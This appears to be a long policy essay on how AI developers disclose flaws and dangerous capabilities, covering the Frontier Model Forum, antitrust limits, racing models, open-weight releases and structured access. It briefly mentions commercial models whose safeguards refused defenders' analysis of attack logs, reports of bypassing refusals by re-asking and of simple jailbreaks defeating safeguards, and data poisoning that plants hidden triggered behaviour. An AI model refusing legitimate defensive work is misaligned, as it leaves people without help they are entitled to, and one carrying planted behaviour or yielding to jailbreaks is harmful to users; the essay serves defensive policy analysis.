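In both the 2008 case and the Spectre case, by contrast, the finder did not make the products that needed the main repair, and made sure that several of the companies that did knew about the flaw. Those competitors then only had to cooperate on a problem they all knew about, without having to volunteer a discovery of their own. For a developer testing its own AI model, volunteering the discovery is the harder step.

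Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free tool that makes it easier for outsiders to report flaws. It turns one set of answers into a standard report and, if the finder agrees, sends it to the relevant developers, coordinators and databases. They designed it with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tool doesn't store reports by default, since a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. It should reduce duplicated work and help warnings reach more companies, but it can't make developers report flaws their own staff have found, or make them act on reports from others.

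A dangerous capability is harder to handle than a flaw, because the model may be working as its developer intended. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), based on interviews with 66 experts, proposes adapting the software process to give defenders, instead of the vendor, time to act before the public is told. Whoever discovers the capability, usually the developer or an outside tester, would tell a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would assess the reports and pass the serious ones to the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm.

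In one of its scenarios, a company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator and tightens its own security. The government's cybersecurity agency confirms the finding, then agencies and the company use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

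The scenario is plausible, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing later put a version of it into practice with private partners. But it assumes that companies will report and that someone in government is ready to receive their reports. According to the proposal, companies had several reasons not to tell the government, and no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as models acting autonomously or deceiving people. The proposal also relied partly on reporting duties under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

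The one-year head start is the most doubtful part. For a capability, r in the embargo formula includes the rate at which other developers match it, and secrecy does little to slow them. Theft or deliberate release of the weights could end the head start sooner. In May 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to soon have models as capable as its own, so defenders may need to begin repairs before they know exactly what the next model can do.

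## What competing AI companies share through the Frontier Model Forum

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers warn competitors about flaws. The main attempt to change this is an agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. By the Forum's account, members have shared information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and in 2026 some of them began sharing signs that Chinese companies were copying their models. It is much less clear whether they warn each other about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models. Such warnings could be the most important kind in an AI emergency, but they are also the kind rivals would most want to receive.

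### The March 2025 agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its staff spent the year before the agreement working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what members could share. The agreement is voluntary and, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, covers three categories of information:

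- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping with weapons of mass destruction, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The Forum has published little about how a warning travels from one company to another. Before the agreement, its staff helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on attackers. Members now have a confidential channel for the teams that build defences. Members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, including improving safeguards, testing models, preparing for incidents and creating training data to fix a known safety gap. On paper, this restriction protects a company that shares, but it would be hard to enforce because engineers can't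 unlearn how a rival's filter works.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test questions for dual-use prompts about biology and cyberattacks. In May, the Forum called the first year's results promising and said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It did not say how many warnings members had shared or give an example of a fix.

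The February update says that members shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but its examples include no finding about a dangerous capability. This omission would be expected if companies were keeping such findings from their rivals, but also if they had shared them and the Forum thought the details too hazardous to mention.

The Forum describes information sharing as a continuous exchange and treats incident response as a separate job, led by the affected company. Although the information-sharing channel was not designed mainly for emergencies, a member could use it to send an urgent warning. However, no public commitment requires the other members to act on that warning by a certain time.

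### When the threat is to the business

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper ones, but a competitor can distil a model without permission by sending it huge numbers of prompts and collecting the answers. In testimony to the US Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such attempts by Chinese firms. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, attributed more than 16 million interactions through more than 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

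The three American companies published their reports in February 2026. By early April they were sharing information through the Forum to detect further attempts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relied on people familiar with the matter.

The companies clearly had a commercial motive, since the copies would compete with their own products, but they also had a safety argument. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that if the copier then releases the new model openly, anyone can misuse it (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

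The speed of this exchange suggests that companies share more readily when their own business is under attack, but the evidence is weak. Members had apparently been exchanging jailbreaks for a year by then, with less obvious commercial benefit. Members also lose little by sharing signs of distillation, because a list of suspicious accounts reveals little about how a model works and they all face the same outside opponent. A better test would be whether members share findings that delay their own products or show rivals how good those products are. There is no public example of a member doing so through the Forum.

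### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated directly by running their internal safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company had its models checked by people who had not built them and might notice different problems.

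In a legal analysis, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) points out that the companies tested only models already available to the public. Customers therefore already had access to any dangerous capability. Testing before release would give more time to prepare, but also give a competitor an early look at the next product.

Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House between 2023 and 2024, well before this exercise. The commitments included sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no measures, four of them about information sharing, and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

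| Measure | Companies that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | 56.3% |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Belongs to a forum or other mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Belongs to one that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | 43.8% |

The perfect score means very little, because every company earned it by joining a large consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that members shared risk information through it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that met the government measure, had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models.

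The scores reflect what companies disclosed by the end of 2024, so they predate the Forum's agreement. They also understate any sharing that companies kept confidential. The Forum's six members had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but this may only show that members publish more about themselves.

### The legal obstacles

American competition law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks exchanging incident reports or testing each other's models would probably pass this test, provided companies don't share prices, release dates or similar commercial plans.

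Under competition law, agreeing to stop work is much riskier than sharing information. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities notifies the others, and all of them pause work on similar models. In an emergency, the warning would usually be lawful, but a joint decision about what to do next might not be. Companies break no competition law if they pause on their own or because a law requires it, but if rivals sign a contract to pause, a court could treat it as an illegal restriction of output.

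The fear became more concrete in September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint alleges possible harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver.

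AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

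The critics are right to be wary of a broad exemption, since the largest developers could use a joint slowdown to protect their lead. This concern applies much less to sharing information about a jailbreak. If companies only share information, clearer official guidance might be enough. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Companies can still ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan, as medical suppliers did in 2020. But private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what the government advises, so guidance would reduce the legal risk without removing it.

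Companies also worry about liability. If a developer warns its rivals that its model gives dangerous advice and someone is later hurt, the warning could become evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A rival that ignored the warning might have a similar problem. The Forum argues that joining a sharing scheme should not by itself trigger a duty to report to regulators, because such a duty would lead companies to share less.

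Trade-secret law is easier to satisfy. It protects information only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing under a confidentiality agreement usually preserves that protection, but publication ends it, so companies have a legal reason to prefer a closed group. Meserole also asked Congress to clarify when agencies might have to release information that companies volunteer.

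### An exemption for sharing, and a centre to do it

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removed similar obstacles to sharing information about ordinary cyberattacks. It lets companies exchange signs of a cyber threat, or defences against it, without breaking antitrust law, as long as they do so to prevent, investigate or limit the threat. The Act also shields them from some lawsuits and preserves their trade-secret rights in what they give the government. It probably covers some of the Forum's exchanges, such as signs that someone is trying to steal model weights. It does not clearly cover a finding that a model can help someone design a pathogen, because that does not involve an attack on a computer system.

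The Law Reform Institute, an American group, has drafted a Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act to fill this gap. As Felstead describes it, companies could exchange information or assistance about a "frontier model risk" if their purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. The antitrust agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the idea, but "assistance" is broad, and companies might argue that it covers a joint slowdown. A narrower law could list what they may exchange and exclude agreements to delay products. Either version would need separate protection against other kinds of liability, since the draft exemption covers only antitrust law.

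Any such protection would also need to last. The 2015 Act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it in mid-November, but only until the end of January 2026. Lawyers are unlikely to approve a new sharing scheme that relies on a law with less than three months left. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, recommends a long-term renewal, apparently of this Act, to make an AI information sharing and analysis centre possible.

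Banks, hospitals and other sectors already have centres where members pool warnings about cyberattacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI under the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want frontier developers and national security agencies to exchange intelligence through the centre. Their main worry is that someone could secretly tamper with a model, and they cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Developers collect much of the same public text, so if one company found the malicious documents, the others could search their own data for them. Gekker and colleagues also want governments to share classified threat intelligence with developers.

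Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. He has an interest in saying so because the Forum runs one of those channels, but he is probably right for the next year or two. A government-backed centre could do things the Forum can't, such as passing on secret intelligence. It would also bring companies' information closer to regulators, which might make companies less willing to share it.

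### How knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

Even if the law were clear, companies might be wise not to share everything. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team i has a capability c_i, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety effort s_i between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of:

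c_i − s_i

The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety effort. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety effort s, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while losing safely is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore holds back only if:

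(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

So the leader chooses Δ/e. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is c/(1 + e). If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose μ/(2e). Each of these choices is capped at 1.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, a leader that has a capability of 1.5 and knows only its own capability chooses a safety effort of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If both teams then learn that the rival is at 1.2, the leader's margin is only 0.3, so it cuts its safety effort to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the rival is instead at 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

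Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| μ | e | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more information makes the race more dangerous. Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but no developer that tests its models is completely ignorant. The realistic comparison is between the last two columns, where learning about a rival raises the risk in two rows, makes no difference in one and lowers it in the last. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found both effects, with revealing capabilities being dangerous when rivals are close and helpful when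 they are far apart. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Sharing a safety technique has a different effect. Suppose the technique halves how much safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c_i − s_i/2 wins. This is equivalent to doubling μ. With e = 1 and both capabilities known, raising μ from 1 to 2 reduces the average chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. In the earlier example, the leader with a margin of 0.3 could make a safety effort of 0.6 instead of 0.3 and still win, which would reduce the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%.

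In this model, a safety fix can backfire if it reduces the danger of recklessness without making caution easier. Suppose a free filter removes a fifth of whatever danger remains, however careful the winner has been. With e = 0.5 and a margin of 0.3, the follower now has more to gain from rushing past. To stay ahead, the leader cuts its safety effort from 0.6 to 0.35, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 52%. Real companies are unlikely to calculate this precisely, but they might well use a better filter to justify an earlier release.

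The model has a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and compete with the same rivals each time, so its numbers can't be used to estimate the actual risk. It does support sharing safety techniques more freely than test scores. Companies should exchange techniques that make safety easier to achieve as widely as the hazard allows. They should be more cautious with test scores for an unreleased system, which may be better sent to people who can prepare defences than to a close competitor.

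### Who is left out

Outsiders can't check what the Forum's members share. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a public archive of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish how many warnings members sent in each category, how long the warnings took to arrive and how many led to a fix. Wang and colleagues similarly recommended that companies report what they had done to meet each of their White House commitments.

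Independent auditors could look at the warnings directly. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, modelled on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight but now plan to go ahead without it, and they have not settled the new body's powers. Auditors certified by the companies they inspect would be better than none, but would not reassure many sceptics.

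The Forum's narrow membership is harder to defend than its secrecy. SpaceXAI and the Canadian developer Cohere are not members. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Gomez as saying the dispute is over who writes the rules and who gets to participate. A small group made sense for the pilot because members had to trust each other and each extra company increases the risk of a leak. But customers of a developer outside the group may remain exposed to a jailbreak that members fixed weeks earlier. In February 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

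No Chinese developers belong to the Forum, and members treat several of them as adversaries in their exchange about distillation. Members have good reasons not to send them working attacks, and Meserole says companies also need guidance on what export-control law lets them share. But if distillation strips out safeguards, as Meserole argues, the developers of distilled models may need safety warnings most. The Forum could tell them that a flaw exists and how to fix it without describing the attack. It has announced no channel for such warnings, and in an emergency its members would have to find the right people at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI while the harm was spreading.

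## Open-weight models as the nearest equivalent of public data

Open weights are the closest thing in AI to the public SARS-CoV-2 genome, since everyone can work from the same file without asking permission. The Frontier Model Forum has no announced way to warn Moonshot AI in an emergency, but its members, like anyone else, can download Moonshot's best model and study it. Open weights have already helped in one emergency. But a new model's weights can themselves be the danger, whereas the genome described a virus that was already spreading. Publishing a model's weights during an emergency would make sense mainly if that model, or an equally capable one, was already widely available.

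### What outsiders can do with the weights

Researchers who use a model through a company's interface see only the text it returns, but with the weights they can also record the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. This could help them look for a hidden behaviour that someone planted in training, because the model's answers might seem normal until a particular phrase triggered it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that some safety research, including some of the institute's own, needs the weights.

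A downloaded model also stays the same, while a company can change or retire the model behind its interface at any time. A second laboratory can therefore run the same version on the same prompts and see whether a failure recurs. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this after the Hugging Face breach in July, since one of the models involved was unreleased. Even with the weights, a laboratory would have needed the prompts, the tools and the test environment to reproduce the breach.

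Outsiders with the weights can test a fix by retraining the model, repeating the prompts that triggered the failure and checking that nothing else has broken. They may still not learn what caused the failure. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

Open weights also let people keep working if a company withdraws its service or its model refuses to help. In July, Hugging Face's security team wanted an AI model to help reconstruct what the intruder had done, but the logs contained real attack commands, which triggered the safeguards of the commercial models it tried. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai). Hugging Face ran the model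 on its own machines, so it didn't have to send the logs to another company. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, reported that the model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and cut days of work to hours.

This is good evidence that open weights can help in an AI emergency, although it is only one case. Hugging Face used the weights as a tool, and they were not those of the models that had attacked it. Closed developers could meet the same need by giving defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, but they would have to approve the defenders in advance, because a company with an intruder in its network can't wait for someone to review its application.

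### What publication rules out

According to AISI, a closed developer can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards when someone gets past them, and withdraw the model, while an open developer permanently gives up these controls. If criminals use a closed model to attack a hospital, the developer may be able to find their accounts and cut them off, but if they run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer has no accounts to close and no logs to give investigators.

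The safeguards trained into a model are released with its weights, but they are weak. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Zhipu's next model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, so they have a commercial interest in this comparison. But according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and US government testers also found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not block attacks.

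### How weights differ from a genome

Keeping the SARS-CoV-2 genome secret would not have slowed a virus that was already spreading. But if a developer finds in testing that an unreleased model can break into widely used software, that capability has not spread yet. Publishing the weights would make it available to everyone at once, which would be more like mailing samples of a new virus to anyone who wanted one than like publishing its genome.

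The genome was also more informative than a model's weights. Virologists could design a test from the sequence alone, but nobody can work out what a large model will do by reading its weights, so researchers have to run it. Running it takes far more equipment than reading a genome. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. In the first hours of an emergency, a plain warning with a few examples of the failure might be more useful to most defenders than the weights.

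An open-weight model's file size won't stop a determined attacker, who can rent computers or pay someone else to host the model. AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models it tested.

The comparison with the genome works best when the dangerous model is already open, because defenders everywhere can start studying it at once without a confidentiality agreement or a company's permission. The comparison works less well for stolen weights. If the thief has not released them, publishing the weights would help defenders study the model but would also give it to every other attacker. Open release removes commercial secrecy as an obstacle, at least for the weights, but does not reduce the hazard.

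### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hazard before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. It announced the model in October 2026 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model was available immediately through the company's services, and the weights were to follow by November 4.

Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's training exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control.

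Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material lowered the score only slightly, by 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the 57 points that the extra training had added. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails with one flaw can usually try another.

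Removing data probably did so little because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing data may work better in biology, where data on dangerous viruses is easier to separate from everything else. In either field, someone with the weights can train the model on the missing data, so a developer that removes data should also measure how much it costs to restore the lost skill.

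Moonshot also defended the release by comparing it with other models. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule gives defenders who use the closed models some time to prepare. But it sets no upper limit on danger, because it allows open models to reach any level that closed models have already reached. An open model could also be more dangerous than a slightly more capable closed one, because the closed model has an operator who can watch for misuse.

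Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the scores with and without the removal, which Maier calls rare. The delay before the weights came out was also useful, because for about twelve days outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still hold back the weights. In July there was a similar gap of eleven days before the planned release of K3's weights, and the two governments published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days is long enough for a quick test, but software maintainers could do little with the results before the weights were public.

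### How long a secret lasts

A company's decision to keep a dangerous capability to itself is useful only until someone else can offer the same capability without restrictions. The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long that takes.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days each open model's weights came out after the first public closed model with the same score on an index of general ability. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had yet passed K3.1 Pro. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running list of its own estimates in *Open-weight models*, and Barry gives the group's latest figure for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

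| Estimate | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |

Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking, which matters more in most emergencies. The true lag may be longer still. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train for tests they have seen. These estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's public release, when its developer may already have known about the capability for months.

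Suppose that a developer warns defenders a months before it releases a model, and that an open model catches up L months after the release. If defenders need f months to write fixes and i months to get users to install them, they finish in time when:

a + L ≥ f + i

If defenders need two months to write the fixes and three to install them, and get one month's warning, they need a lag of at least four months. They would finish two months early with a six-month lag and two months late with a two-month lag. Each extra month of warning reduces the lag they need by a month, so developers should tell defenders as soon as they find the capability. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that no attacker steals the weights, gets past the closed model's safeguards or builds a similar model privately.

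Details of a particular flaw can lose their protection much sooner. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 in computing each time, the model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases. The developer of a closed model might have noticed and blocked someone doing this, but nobody can block the use of a downloaded model.

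A short lag also weakens the commercial argument for secrecy. If free models will match a company's new capability within months, the company loses less by describing it to the people who need to prepare. Those months can still be worth a lot of money, so companies may not accept this argument.

### The case for and against open release

The main arguments were made before the evidence was available. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argued that some models would soon be too dangerous to release openly, because users could remove the safeguards and nobody could recall the copies. It also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of open release in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access or releasing a model in stages.

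Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied to this kind of worry in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked critics to show the marginal risk of an open model, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing technology such as search engines and closed models. A model that repeats instructions from a public website adds little risk. They found that the research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. They also stressed that open models let more people study AI and build on it.

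Their test partly supports Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's open model already scored higher at hacking, so the release added little to what an attacker could download. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the previous release, so the total risk can grow quickly even when each release adds little. The hacking scores of Moonshot's open models rose from 33% to 81% in little more than three months.

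GLM-5.3 was a larger test. Fasano and colleagues judged that it had strong skills similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders five months earlier. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert at first saw little sign of harm, and argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been openly released in April. A wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

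October's flaws don't settle the argument, because closed models find flaws too and many of the disclosures came from people trying to fix them. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos's argument is stronger for organisations that are slow to update their software, but Delangue is right about companies like Hugging Face, which have the staff and computers to run a large model themselves.

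The 2026 tests mostly support Seger and colleagues' view that safeguards fail easily. They have also made the marginal risk of hacking much easier to demonstrate than it was in 2024, though they have not yet shown the catastrophe that some people predicted. They provide little evidence about biology, where a single success could do far more damage.

Governments have so far done little to control open releases. According to Mozilla, Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped K3.1 Pro, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in December. In October China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malicious software or find flaws, which might eventually affect its own open developers. The White House's voluntary framework provides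 for cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but reportedly leaves out open ones. Open models need review before release more than closed ones do, because a closed developer can still correct its mistakes afterwards.

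## Project Glasswing and restricted access to a hazardous model

Structured access lets a developer give chosen outsiders controlled use of a dangerous model while keeping the weights on its own machines. Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 began giving selected defenders an unreleased model that was unusually good at hacking. Rival companies joined, and the partners found thousands of serious flaws. But open-source maintainers fixed the flaws much more slowly than the model found them. In June, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off the next version of the model for everyone.

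### Lending a model without handing it over

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the first full account of the idea, starting from the difficulty of publishing only part of what you know. Someone who holds facts, such as a patient's medical record, can reveal some and keep the rest private. Instructions are harder to divide, because a person who knows enough to use a technology well usually knows enough to misuse it. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't generate text with the release alone, but anyone who found a substitute for the missing code online had full use of the chatbot.

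A developer can, however, let others use a model without giving them a copy. Shevlane described two kinds of control that this requires. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either through the model's training or through procedures such as vetting users and monitoring their requests. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Keeping the model on the developer's computers provides most of this second kind of control.

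One objection to restricting access is that it gives developers power over everyone else, which they may use to make money. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that a shared platform could host many developers' models and decide who gets what. Shevlane also argued that open release lets people use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it. That is true, but a hospital that had been refused access would probably accept having no say over others' use if it could use the model itself.

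Outside testers need more access to a model than ordinary users do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access into three levels.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers | Very little | Minor updates and low-risk models |
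| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal numbers, such as how likely the model thought each word was | A substantial amount | Models with a large jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | See all the internals and retrain the model | Nearly everything relevant | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Deeper access lets testers catch dangers that prompting alone can miss. It also exposes more of the developer's secrets. A tester can work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and one who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think contracts and technical safeguards can probably manage these risks. They also treat time as a form of access. Two outside groups had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In an emergency testers might not get even a week, so they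 would need their methods and contracts ready beforehand.

### When the tester has secrets too

A tester may hold hazardous information of its own, such as questions about biological weapons. If it sends them to the developer's servers, the developer can read them, and they may end up in the training data of a later model, which would spoil the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, avoided this with a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The test goes roughly like this:

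1. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both parties check that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted. Each also sends code, and may black out parts of it if the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
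4. Once both parties have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

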